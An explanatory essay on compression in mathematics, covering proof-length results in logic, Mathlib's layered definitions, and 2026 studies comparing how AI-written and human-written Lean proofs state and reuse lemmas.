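Compression in mathematics means naming a repeated or general pattern once and then reusing the name. Let A₁ stand for the string xx, A₂ for A₁A₁, A₃ for A₂A₂ and so on. Each string is twice as long as the one before, so Aₙ stands for 2ⁿ letters. Thirty such definitions fit on one page, and the last names a string of more than a billion letters. Lemmas save space in the same way. If the proof of each lemma uses the previous lemma twice, then writing out the proof of the thirtieth without citing the others requires copying the proof of the first more than 500 million times.

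A billion x's compress well because they follow a pattern, but most strings have none. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions that use at most 989 zeros and ones. Each description can pick out only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten symbols. Different definitions can change which strings these are, but the same limit applies.

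Proofs are not random strings, so this doesn't show that most proofs are incompressible. The relevant length here is also that of a text a proof checker can verify directly, including its definitions and lemmas, rather than that of any description that identifies the proof. "The alphabetically first of the shortest Lean proofs of the Riemann hypothesis" identifies one proof exactly, and a computer with unlimited time could find it by trying every string, but the phrase is not a short proof. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with π. A short program prints its digits, but nobody knows of repeated blocks in them that definitions could abbreviate.

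### No formula for the length of the shortest proof

In any consistent system that covers ordinary arithmetic, no computable function of n, however fast it grows, limits the length of the shortest proof for every theorem of n symbols. A limit of 2ⁿ symbols, for example, fails for some theorems.

Suppose that a computable function b did give such a bound. A computer could then decide whether any given statement is a theorem. It would compute b(n), list every string up to that length, and run the proof checker on each. The statement would be a theorem exactly when one of those strings proved it. But the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can decide this for every statement of arithmetic, so no such function b exists.

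No computable function of a theorem's length can therefore bound the length of its shortest proof. Any such function fails for infinitely many theorems, because if it failed for only finitely many, one could raise its values to cover them. Adding new definitions doesn't remove this limit, since the argument assumes only that a program can check proofs.

This result concerns all theorems together and gives no information about any particular one. Given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a computer could in principle find the shortest one by testing every shorter string. This is hopeless in practice, because an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100.

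Exhaustive methods can be hopeless even for a system simple enough that a program can decide every statement. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, Larry Stockmeyer and Meyer studied such a language, which can express only simple facts about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that a circuit able to decide every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, too many to fit in the known universe even if each were the size of a proton. This limit applies to machines as much as to people, though it concerns deciding whether sentences are true, not how long their proofs are.

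### Stronger axioms can give shorter proofs

A stronger system of axioms proves new theorems, and in 1936 Kurt Gödel pointed out that it can also give much shorter proofs of some old ones. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes his result, which compares arithmetic at different levels, called orders. At the first order, phrases like "for all x" range only over numbers. At the second they can also range over sets of numbers, at the third over sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof has some length l at one order but is longer than g(l) at the order below.

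One way to see how this can happen is to consider a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel's methods make possible:

"Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

Peano arithmetic, the standard set of first-order axioms for whole numbers, can express the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also refute it by checking that proof. So, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by going through every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. Because the sentence is true, every proof of it in Peano arithmetic, including this one, has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Second-order arithmetic can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can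 turn the consistency argument above into a proof of manageable length.

### What happens when the lemmas go

Logicians have also measured how much space lemmas save by removing them from proofs. In the system that Gerhard Gentzen published in 1935, lemmas are used through a step called a cut, which concludes B from a proof of A and a proof of B that uses A. Gentzen showed how to remove every cut from a proof in first-order logic, where "for all" ranges over individual objects but not over sets or properties of them. The resulting proof is very direct, because every formula in it is roughly a piece of the theorem, but it can be enormous.

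Copying out lemmas wherever they occur explains some of the growth, as in the example of thirty lemmas. General lemmas can save far more because one can apply them to each other. A simple instruction, "twice", shows how. It turns any action into the same action done two times, and the action can itself be an instruction such as "twice":

- twice step = 2 steps
- (twice twice) step = 4 steps
- ((twice twice) twice) step = 16 steps
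- (((twice twice) twice) twice) step = 65,536 steps

In the third line, "twice twice" means "do it four times", and doubling four times gives 2⁴, or 16. The fourth line doubles 16 times, which gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Each extra "twice" raises 2 to the power of the previous total, so a fifth would give 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, a number with 19,729 digits.

Proofs closely resemble programs. In Lean's logic, a lemma is a function that takes proofs of its assumptions and returns a proof of its conclusion. Removing the lemmas is like running a program until only its most basic steps are left.

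V. P. Orevkov, in *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (1979), constructed a series of theorems whose proofs stay short with cuts, but without cuts grow like an ever taller tower of exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) shows that if the most complicated formula in the original proof has d layers of logical structure, the tower can be as high as d minus a constant. Since d can be any size, no tower of fixed height bounds the lengthening for every proof. Deeply layered lemmas can therefore shorten a proof far more than many simple ones.

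### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published a small argument whose proof fits on a page in one system and could not fit in the universe in another. It has five premises, given here in ordinary notation:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D.

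The first three premises define a function f(n, x) that grows extremely fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below it, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger still.

The obvious proof starts from premise 4 and applies premise 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). Showing that 6 has property D takes five applications, so showing it for f(5, 5) takes f(5, 5) − 1. Boolos proved that no first-order proof is short enough to write out. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes the bound that every derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols.

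Second-order logic allows a much shorter route. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then has four steps:

- N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. So everything in N has property D.
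- If n and x are in N, so is f(n, x).
- Therefore f(5, 5) is in N, and so it has property D.

The third step uses an induction inside another induction and requires no calculation. When n = 1, f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value is 2 more than the one before, so all the values are in N. Now suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is in N. If f(n + 1, x) is in N, the next value is f(n, f(n + 1, x)), which is also in N by assumption, because it applies f(n, ·) to something in N.

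Ketland divided a version of this argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified each one quickly. The short proof works because it can use sets, so the usual axioms of set theory would do just as well as second-order logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, point out that the example goes against the usual lesson for computer science students that a more expressive language makes problems harder to solve.

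A short proof is only useful if someone can find it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several automated provers that work in higher-order logic. The provers could not solve it unaided. Given two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set", several of them found the necessary lemmas and a short proof. A single combined definition was also enough, and with it the prover E found a proof in a few milliseconds. The provers could therefore find the lemmas, but people had to supply the definitions. These provers search by fixed rules and, unlike current AI systems, had not learned from the mathematical literature, so the test doesn't show what current systems can do.

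People often make this kind of jump. Readers easily see that the inference is valid, and Boolos thought this was strong evidence that human reasoning doesn't work like a standard first-order system. Ketland's 2005 paper gives an everyday example. If 100 people in a room each live in one of the 99 houses on a street, at least two of them share a house. Anyone can see this, and a mathematician can prove it in a few lines about sets and functions. A first-order proof that mentions only the people and the houses would probably need more than 100 million symbols.

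### Why some things compress and others don't

These results show that huge savings are possible, but not where in mathematics to expect them. Aksenov and colleagues approach that question with a simplified model, in which a fully written-out proof is a string of symbols and a definition or lemma is a name for part of a string. They compare two kinds of monoid. A monoid is a collection of things that can be joined together to make more. In a free monoid the order of the letters matters, so ab and ba are different. In a free commutative monoid only the number of each letter matters, so ab and ba are the same.

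With a single letter, the commutative case is counting with tally marks. Writing 999,999 takes 999,999 marks. If we add names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes 54 symbols, nine of each kind, and no smaller number takes more. Naming each further power of ten multiplies the range by ten and adds only nine symbols to the longest expression. Ordinary decimal notation works this way, and Aksenov and colleagues treat it as the original example of mathematical compression.

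Other sets of names make numbers even shorter to write but are harder to remember. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is a sum of at most four squares, so if every square has a name, four symbols are enough for any number. However, covering the numbers up to a million this way takes about 1,000 names instead of five.

Names shorten strings much less when order matters, by the same counting argument as for zeros and ones. Suppose we have two letters and add 1,022 names, for a total of 1,024, or 2¹⁰, symbols. There are 2¹⁰ˢ ways to write s symbols in a row, but 2¹¹ˢ strings of length 11s, so when s is large nearly all of those strings need more than s symbols. A thousand names therefore can't shorten typical long strings even elevenfold. Aksenov and colleagues prove that the savings remain limited to a constant factor even if the number of names of each length grows as a fixed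 power of that length. Doing much better would require naming a large share of all strings.

The difference comes from how fast the number of things to describe grows with length. Up to length 20, there are 21 tallies and more than two million strings made from two letters. A few well-chosen names can cover a collection that grows slowly, but not one that grows exponentially. The growth rate matters more than the order of the letters. In some monoids order matters but the number of elements grows only as a power of the length, and the trick with powers of ten still works.

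Aksenov and colleagues argue that human mathematics resembles the commutative case. By "human mathematics" they mean the mathematics people find, or would value if AI systems found it for them. They believe it is a thin, slowly growing part of formal mathematics, which includes everything one can validly deduce and grows exponentially.

### Mathlib with every name unfolded

To test this, they analysed a version of Mathlib from October 2025 with about 464,000 entries. For each entry they measured its depth, the number of layers of definitions and lemmas beneath it. They also measured what they call its wrapped length, the number of words and symbols in its source code. They then calculated its unwrapped length, the number of basic symbols it would contain if one replaced every name with what it stands for, all the way down.

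The unwrapped length roughly doubles with each of some 300 layers, while the wrapped length barely changes, typically staying between 50 and 120. So Mathlib behaves much like the names A₁, A₂, A₃ above. One entry of seven words and symbols unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ basic ones. The entry that is longest when unwrapped, a result in algebraic geometry, reaches about 10¹⁰⁴. These totals count every repeated use separately. No computer writes out the unwrapped versions, because it stores each lemma once and refers back to it.

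Powers of ten show the same pattern. Each is ten copies of the one before, so the definitions stay the same length as the numbers grow. In the model where order matters and names are scarce, a name would almost never occur inside another name, so there would be almost no layers.

The fit isn't perfect. Each extra word or symbol in the source of a Mathlib entry goes with an increase of about 30 percent in the entry's unwrapped length, whereas the two lengths would be unrelated if entries were like powers of ten. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes a core of true building blocks with more ordinary statements, but they can't yet say which entries belong to the core.

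The data might well look like this even if the thesis were wrong. Unwrapped length doubles at each layer in any library whose entries use the layer below about twice, so a large computer program would probably show the same growth. Contributors to Mathlib also write and revise it with reuse in mind. The analysis counts how often one entry uses another but ignores the order, so it can't directly test whether order matters. The measurements show that human mathematics compresses enormously, but the paper has no sample of the rest of formal mathematics, so it can't show that the rest compresses less.

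Aksenov and colleagues support that half of the claim with an argument from computer science. A formula that combines 300 yes-or-no variables using "and", "or" and "not" has about 10⁹⁰ possible settings. The statement that none of these makes the formula true may take only a page to write, but researchers believe that for typical hard formulas, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of variables. Definitions don't help shorten it, because a formula like this has no structure to name.

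The paper bases this on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. But the argument needs the stronger conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, which implies that some formulas without solutions have no short proof that they have none. Even this applies to the hardest formulas, not typical ones. Still, most experts would probably accept the conclusion.

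### A map of every provable statement

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) represents everything provable in a given system as a hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join any number of points. Each point is a provable statement, with the axioms at the bottom, and each link is a deduction. A link must be able to join more than two points because a deduction usually has several premises, as when "A" and "A implies B" together give B. A proof is the part of the hypergraph that leads from the axioms up to a theorem.

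Their deliberately silly example shows how fast this object grows. It starts with ten provable statements and joins every pair with "and". Ignoring small factors, this gives 100 new statements, then 10,000, and 10³² after five rounds. All are true, but none is worth knowing. They call human mathematics a small "ribbon" through this mass of statements, and ask whether a machine could recognize the ribbon from its shape alone.

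In this picture, a lemma or definition replaces a region with one point, which shortens every proof that passes through the region. But each new name is one more thing to try at every step, so it becomes harder to choose the right one. A good abstraction has to save more work than it adds to remembering and searching. Finding one is itself a large search, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the abstraction.

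Barkeshli and colleagues use a rough estimate to argue that AI systems also depend on abstraction. If a searcher has b plausible choices at each step, finding a proof of m steps takes about bᵐ attempts. With two choices per step, a machine a billion times faster than a person reaches proofs only about 30 steps longer, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Even if good judgement cuts b to 1.1, the gain is only about 217 steps. To go much further, the machine needs better lemmas, which make m smaller. They conclude that AI agents, like people, will have to "hew to compressible paths".

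The estimate describes a search that has to find the whole proof in one go. Barkeshli and colleagues themselves note that if an agent can guess good milestones, it can prove the stretches between them separately, and the amounts of computation add up instead of multiplying. This helps explain how machines can produce proofs with millions of lines, and it makes 30 or 217 steps a poor guide to how long a machine's proof can be. Still, a proof that unfolds to 10¹⁰⁰ steps and has no shorter form is out of reach for any machine, so every proof a machine finds must be short by that standard.

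A machine could produce only compressible mathematics and still write proofs that people could not read. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a person and an AI might work most naturally at scales that differ by a factor of a million, which they consider small compared with the size of the hypergraph. For a reader, that is the difference between a 100-page paper and 100 million pages. They also expect different reasoners to find different abstractions useful. A superhuman mathematician might be satisfied with a two-page account of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while people find many of the lemmas in formal libraries too trivial to mention.

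Human mathematics also compresses more in some fields than in others. Barkeshli and colleagues remark that Cliff Taubes, who works in geometry and analysis, finds it hard to write a paper of under 100 pages, while ten pages are often enough in algebra. They suspect that arguments in analysis follow common patterns that experts recognize but nobody has managed to turn into reusable lemmas.

### Does a shorter proof help the reader?

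Compressing a proof shifts some of the reader's work from following the proof to learning its vocabulary. A seven-word proof is easy only for someone who already knows what the words mean, and in Mathlib that can involve hundreds of layers of definitions. People can learn such a vocabulary because they learn it gradually and use it for many theorems. If a machine invents definitions to shorten a single proof, the reader has to learn them all for one result.

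A short proof, such as OTTER's thirty-line proof about groups, can also be opaque without any unfamiliar vocabulary. The mathematician David Isles argued in 1992 that a convincing proof needs correct steps from accepted assumptions and must also meet certain "global conditions" to make sense as a whole. Isles was writing about very large numbers, and had in mind sceptics who doubt that an expression like 10 to the power 10¹⁰ names a number in the ordinary sense. The shortness of Boolos's proof would not be enough to persuade such a sceptic, since the proof reaches f(5, 5) without counting up to it.

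The shortest proof of a theorem is therefore probably not the clearest. Sernau's readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. A lower limit on length is still informative when it is very high, because nobody will read a whole proof of a theorem if even the shortest one has a million pages.

### Are the theorems that people want compressible?

Aksenov and colleagues hope that compression could guide AI systems towards mathematics worth finding. One way they measure how interesting a theorem is is to divide the length of its proof by the length of its statement, after compressing both. Short statements with long proofs score highly, as one would want for Fermat's Last Theorem.

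Aksenov and colleagues also give a case in which the measure fails. Consider the theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that if the system is consistent and rich enough, any proof of this theorem within the system has at least about √k symbols, whatever definitions one adds. If k is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, the statement is short, but its proof needs at least about 10 to the power 5 × 10⁹ symbols. Aksenov and colleagues argue that few people would find such a theorem interesting by itself, since it belongs to an endless family of similar ones. They propose to correct the measure with a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a theorem also scores highly if other valuable theorems depend on it.

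This reply is reasonable, but dismissing every incompressible theorem as uninteresting would make the thesis true by definition. The Pythagorean triples theorem is a harder case. Its proof shows that a large formula of yes-or-no variables has no solution, which is the kind of statement that Aksenov and colleagues expect to lie outside human mathematics. The formula has some structure, but even the compressed proof is far too long for a person to read. Mathematicians cared about the answer anyway, and a question can be natural and easy to state even if its answer has no short proof.

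Human mathematics may also look compressible because of how people collected it. Until recently, a theorem entered the literature only if somebody could find and write down a proof, so theorems with only very long proofs stayed out. Barkeshli and colleagues say this selection effect surely explains part of the pattern. They think the rest is due to people having clever ways of proving the statements that come up in practice. Machine proofs of famous problems can help separate the two explanations, because people chose those problems before anyone knew how long the proofs would be.

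Aksenov and colleagues also imagine that the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is 10¹⁰⁰ lines long. They leave open whether the conjecture would then count as human mathematics. Such a theorem would not make machine proofs harder for humans to understand, because no machine could find its proof either, and the problem would look unsolved. The difficult cases are theorems whose shortest proofs are between a few thousand pages and the longest a data centre can handle. None of the results from logic shows how many of the theorems people care about are in that range.

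## Are machine-written proofs harder to reuse than human ones?

Mathematicians mostly reuse a proof by citing the lemmas in it. If an author proves something useful in the middle of a long argument and never states it as a lemma, the next person who needs it can't cite it and has to prove it again. Three studies from late 2026 compared AI-written Lean code with human-written code, and all three found that AI systems leave more of their intermediate results inside longer proofs without stating them as lemmas. The size of the difference depends heavily on the measure, and some of the difference has little to do with AI.

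### A step that saves nothing

This toy proof, adapted from Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), contains a step that it could do without:

```
example (x y z : ℕ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The claim is that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1. The line beginning `have` proves the intermediate claim x ≤ z and names it `hxz`. The last line then uses the fact that anything no larger than z is also no larger than z + 1. Since the proof uses `hxz` only once, the author could have made the proof slightly shorter by skipping the name and writing `Nat.le_succ_of_le (le_trans hxy hyz)`.

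An intermediate claim that a proof uses only once may still help a reader see at a glance what a step in the proof achieves. Human authors often make such claims, and Mathlib's proofs use 74 percent of their intermediate claims exactly once.

An intermediate claim saves space only when a proof uses it more than once. Suppose a proof uses a 20-step argument in three places and a 10-step argument in two, and has 10 other steps. Written out in full, the proof has 90 steps. Aryal counts one step for naming an argument and one more for each use.

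- Naming only the 10-step argument brings the proof down to 83 steps.
- Naming only the 20-step argument brings it down to 54.
- Naming both brings it down to 47.

"Realized compression" is the share of the available saving that the author obtains. Aryal counts savings in halvings, so the available saving in going from 90 steps to 47 is log₂(90/47), or about 0.94 of a halving. An author who names only the long argument saves 0.74 of a halving, or 79 percent of the available saving. An author who names only the short one gets 12 percent. The measure excludes claims that save nothing, like `hxz`, which Aryal counts separately.

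### 96 projects against Mathlib

Aryal randomly sampled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics. The sample contains about 36,000 theorems and is about as large as a MacBook Air could compile. Mathlib is a demanding comparison because its contributors review and polish everything in it. Aryal therefore added two human research projects that, like OpenAI's, each aim at a particular result. They formalize Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the theorem that a sphere can be turned inside out.

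| Proofs of at least ten steps | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that their own intermediate claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Realized compression, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Realized compression, proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The last row is the fairest comparison. Automation here means tactics such as `ring`, whose output is repetitive and contains no pieces that an author can name. About 21 percent of OpenAI's proofs call such tactics, compared with 4 percent of Mathlib's. Leaving those proofs out narrows the gap between OpenAI and Mathlib from 42 percentage points to 31. It also brings the human research projects almost level with Mathlib, so working toward a single result doesn't fully explain OpenAI's low figure. The difficulty of organizing longer proofs doesn't explain it either, because when Aryal grouped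 proofs by size, Mathlib did better in every group from 30 steps up.

The amounts behind these percentages are small. On average, naming every repeated piece worth naming would shorten an OpenAI proof by about 8 percent from its fully written-out form, and a Mathlib proof by about 3 percent. The pieces actually named shorten OpenAI's proofs by a little over 2 percent and Mathlib's by about 2 percent. OpenAI's system therefore saves about as much as people do, but it leaves far more repetition behind. Only about one OpenAI proof in 90 could be cut to half its length by naming more of its repeated pieces. Some Mathlib proofs could also be shortened a great deal. One of them, which calculates that a certain 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1, takes 561,653 steps but would take 21,052 if its repeated pieces were named.

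The evidence on useless claims is stronger. A randomly chosen OpenAI project has more of this waste than a randomly chosen Mathlib project 95 percent of the time, or 94 percent when automation is excluded from both. It has more than a randomly chosen human research project 85 percent of the time.

Aryal also measured three smaller AI-written collections. A formalization of sphere packing by an AI system called Gauss had the lowest realized compression, 14 percent. Its mix of proof steps was nevertheless closer to human code than any other AI system's, so an AI can learn to write in a human style without learning to reuse its own work.

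### First impressions that failed

Several of Aryal's early results did not hold up under closer checking. The median number of steps per theorem was 27 in OpenAI's projects and 18.5 in Mathlib, but most of that difference comes from automation, and the median in the human research projects was even higher, at 29, so the difference is not good evidence that AI is long-winded. Authors also seemed to have more to gain from intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs, but that difference disappeared among proofs without automation.

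A third result depended on the size of the sample. Aryal measured how much each project saved by proving lemmas once and citing them. After 67 projects, OpenAI appeared to save more than Mathlib, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with all 94 projects large enough to include.

One correction, however, revealed a difference between OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib's. Among proofs without redundancy, OpenAI's steps were harder to predict for a simple language model trained on Mathlib's proofs. Across all proofs, OpenAI's steps were no harder to predict than Mathlib's, because redundant claims are easy to predict and lowered OpenAI's average difficulty.

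Claude wrote all the code for the study at Aryal's direction, so an independent check for mistakes was important. Aryal used a theorem of logic that limits how much a proof can grow when certain simple intermediate claims are removed. In the first version of the analysis, more than half of the relevant Mathlib proofs appeared to exceed that limit, which led Aryal to two errors in the program. After further corrections, every proof stayed within the limit.

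The measure's main weakness is that it finds only exact repetition. A good lemma is usually a general statement that a proof applies to different objects in different places, and Aryal's program does not count those uses as the same argument. The figures therefore leave out the kind of compression that saves mathematicians the most work.

### Results that other files cannot use

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared seven whole libraries. Mathlib, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics) count as human-written because people review every contribution. AI systems wrote the other four, with little or no line-by-line review. The largest of those, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. The paper also measured a collection of one-off proofs that the Mathlib community writes and reviews but keeps outside the main library.

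| | Three human-written libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs | Four AI-written libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.89 | 0.81–3.22 |
| Theorems with at least one inline claim | 10–21% | 31% | 25–49% |
| Declarations marked private | 1–4% | 3% | 14–37% |
| Declarations that are instances | 5–11% | 6% | 1–3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 19% | 44–54% |

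An inline claim, such as `hxz`, is made inside a proof, where no other theorem can cite it. The last three rows concern how easily other people can use what a library does state openly. A declaration is a named item, such as a definition or theorem, and no other file can use it if its author marks it private. An instance registers something in Lean as an example of a general structure. Once the Gaussian integers are registered as a ring, for example, every theorem about rings applies to them automatically. Explicit arguments are details a user must supply when citing a theorem. In the toy proof, x, y and z are explicit even though Lean could infer them from the two assumptions.

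The middle column separates the effect of who wrote a proof from the effect of why they wrote it. When Mathlib contributors write a proof for its own sake, they make about as many inline claims as appear in the two tidiest AI-written libraries. So a good part of the difference in proof structure may come from writing to reach a result rather than to build a library. Purpose doesn't explain the differences in the other rows, because people writing one-off proofs still leave their declarations open to others and connect them to general structures.

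Counts of actual reuse are less one-sided. Among declarations used at least once elsewhere in the same library, the share used two or more times was within the range of Mathlib's subject areas for three of the four AI-written libraries. The exception is Atlas, where declarations used exactly once make up 61 percent of the text, compared with 31 percent in Mathlib. Most of these declarations in Atlas belong to chains in which each lemma is used only by the next. A file written this way is one long proof split into pieces, although it looks modular.

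Asher and Pellegrino mention two earlier findings that fit this pattern. In one, two AI systems designed to build their own libraries of lemmas and functions rarely reused what was in them. In the other, language models wrote new proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and cited basic elements such as definitions and postulates far more often than human proofs do. Human proofs more often cite earlier propositions instead.

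### Twenty times longer

The largest reported gap comes from a December paper that used 156,127 Mathlib theorems to compare 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long. They also had far higher "compression debt", which measures how much of a proof its author wrote out in full instead of dividing it into named lemmas. These figures are second-hand and need more caution than Aryal's, because they come from Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper.

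Aryal's medians of 27 and 18.5 steps differ by much less than a factor of twenty, perhaps because Aryal counted every theorem in a project, including small lemmas, while the December comparison concerns main theorems, where the hardest work is. The length of a statement is also a poor guide to how hard it is to prove, since even Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. OpenAI's agents were working on open problems, which may need longer proofs than other theorems with equally short statements, whether a human or a machine writes them.

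The paper also found that both people and agents were less likely to build on a theorem with a higher compression debt. Among theorems of the same length, those the agents chose had the same debt as those people chose. The agents therefore seem to prefer building on the same kind of theorems as people do, even though what they write is different.

One result in *Lean Census* appears to point the other way. In every library, theorems that others use contain more inline claims on average than unused ones (0.28 versus 0.09 in Mathlib, and 3.47 versus 2.17 in Atlas). Important theorems may well have both long proofs and many users, which would hide any tendency to avoid messier proofs. Still, the number of inline claims is not enough to predict whether anybody will cite a theorem.

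### What agents do with an unfinished project

Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, studied the process of writing formal proofs, which finished code doesn't show. They took nine large human collaborations in Lean, with more than 6,000 saved sets of changes in total. For each set of changes, they restored the project to its state just before and told an AI agent to take the next step, so they could compare the agent's work with what people had done. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all several releases behind the models of December 2026.

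The agents mostly filled gaps. Between 59 and 92 percent of the items they modified contained a `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, compared with 19 percent for people. The agents also made larger changes, with a median of 84 to 150 characters, compared with 20 for people.

People reorganized much more than the three agents did. They removed 4,913 definitions and lemmas, while the agents removed between 57 and 618 each. When people changed something, they also changed something connected to it 62 percent of the time, compared with 18 to 31 percent for the agents. People were also more willing to work on the densely connected lemmas in the middle of a project. The agents tended to avoid these and work on the basic facts at one end and the final theorems at the other. Reorganizing the middle helps reuse most, because lemmas there often support many later results.

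The agents also tended to choose proofs whose text a language model assigned low probability, and rewrote them to be more typical. The measurements don't show whether this tidied the proofs or removed unusual ideas that people had put there deliberately.

An agent told only to take the next step could reasonably fill a gap, because a `sorry` is the only explicit sign of unfinished work. A person can also use a `sorry` for planning, to mark something they have decided to leave until later. The experiment is better evidence of what agents do by default than of what they could do if asked to look for duplicated lemmas.

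### Age, subject and incentives

Mathlib has had years of maintenance that new AI-written libraries have not. *OPAL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 41 percent of the changes people make to Mathlib only improve existing proofs, for example by shortening them, removing duplicates or making them faster to check. Of those changes, 62 percent involve more than one file.

Age doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, though. CSLib and PhysLib are also younger and less maintained than Mathlib, but they are still closer to it than the AI-written libraries are. According to Barlark, the compression-debt paper found that review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent over several years. At that rate, they will not bring AI-written proofs down to human length. The finding is compatible with 41 percent of changes being maintenance if most of those changes make a library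 faster or better organized without shortening its proofs much.

Subject matter is harder to rule out, because the number of inline claims per theorem varies by a factor of 17 among Mathlib's own subject areas. Neither Aryal's comparison of proof steps nor *Lean Census* adjusts for subject matter. The closest match is between CSLib, which is human-written, and CSLib Frontier, an AI-written library that covers the same subject and builds on CSLib. CSLib has 0.31 inline claims per theorem, and 4 percent of its declarations are private. CSLib Frontier has 1.61 inline claims per theorem, and 19 percent of its declarations are private, but it is more than 30 times larger and has different aims. Zador's atlas doesn't help much here because it compares the fields that different proofs draw on, and a proof can draw entirely on familiar fields without making any of its intermediate results available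 for reuse.

Training is a plausible cause, though none of these studies isolates it. If developers reward a model whenever a proof checker accepts its proof, the model is barely penalized for redundant claims and gets no reward for lemmas that would help somebody else. That could explain why AI systems write sprawling proofs. Aryal provides some support for this explanation, noting that even the first language-model prover for Lean produced proofs shorter than Mathlib's more than a third of the time, so using a language model doesn't inevitably make proofs long.

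Reuse also depends on how well organizations cooperate. In a February discussion among Lean users, Buzzard (2026) asked what would happen in the long run to a library that AI built quickly to let people at least state problems from the Langlands program in Lean. Bryan Wang replied that any collapse would have non-technical causes, and that AI companies might not cooperate with one another as well as Mathlib's contributors do. Two companies could each write excellent lemmas but duplicate each other's work.

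### How much automatic shortening removes

If incentives are the problem, a model rewarded for brevity should write shorter proofs. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in a competition to rewrite 60 existing Lean proofs. The score averages the reduction in length, the reduction in computation needed to check the proof, and the share of other specified Lean versions on which the new proof still works. Entrants could spend at most $3 on AI per proof.

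Their system gives the original proof to an off-the-shelf OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, which suggests rewrites. Lean compiles and measures each one, usually within seconds, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best score so far. A conventional program then tries to trim the best rewrite further. Across the 60 proofs, length fell by an average of 80 percent and checking effort by 83 percent. The whole run cost $170 and took less than four and a half hours.

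The 60 proofs came from six sources. Competition problems shrank most, by 96 percent, but proofs from the human-reviewed CSLib and PhysLib also shrank by about 70 percent. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of a typical AI-written proof is waste. An AI proof twenty times as long as a human one would still be twenty times as long if both shrank by 80 percent. To show that automatic shortening closes the gap, researchers would need to run it on matched AI and human proofs and compare the shortened versions.

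Some of the system's edits remove waste, such as steps that had no effect or duplicate branches of an argument. Others replace the last part of a proof with a single call to a powerful tactic, which shortens the text but hides the reasoning. The rules allow changes only to the body of each proof, so the system can't turn a claim inside a proof into a separate lemma, and the theorems available for others to cite stay the same.

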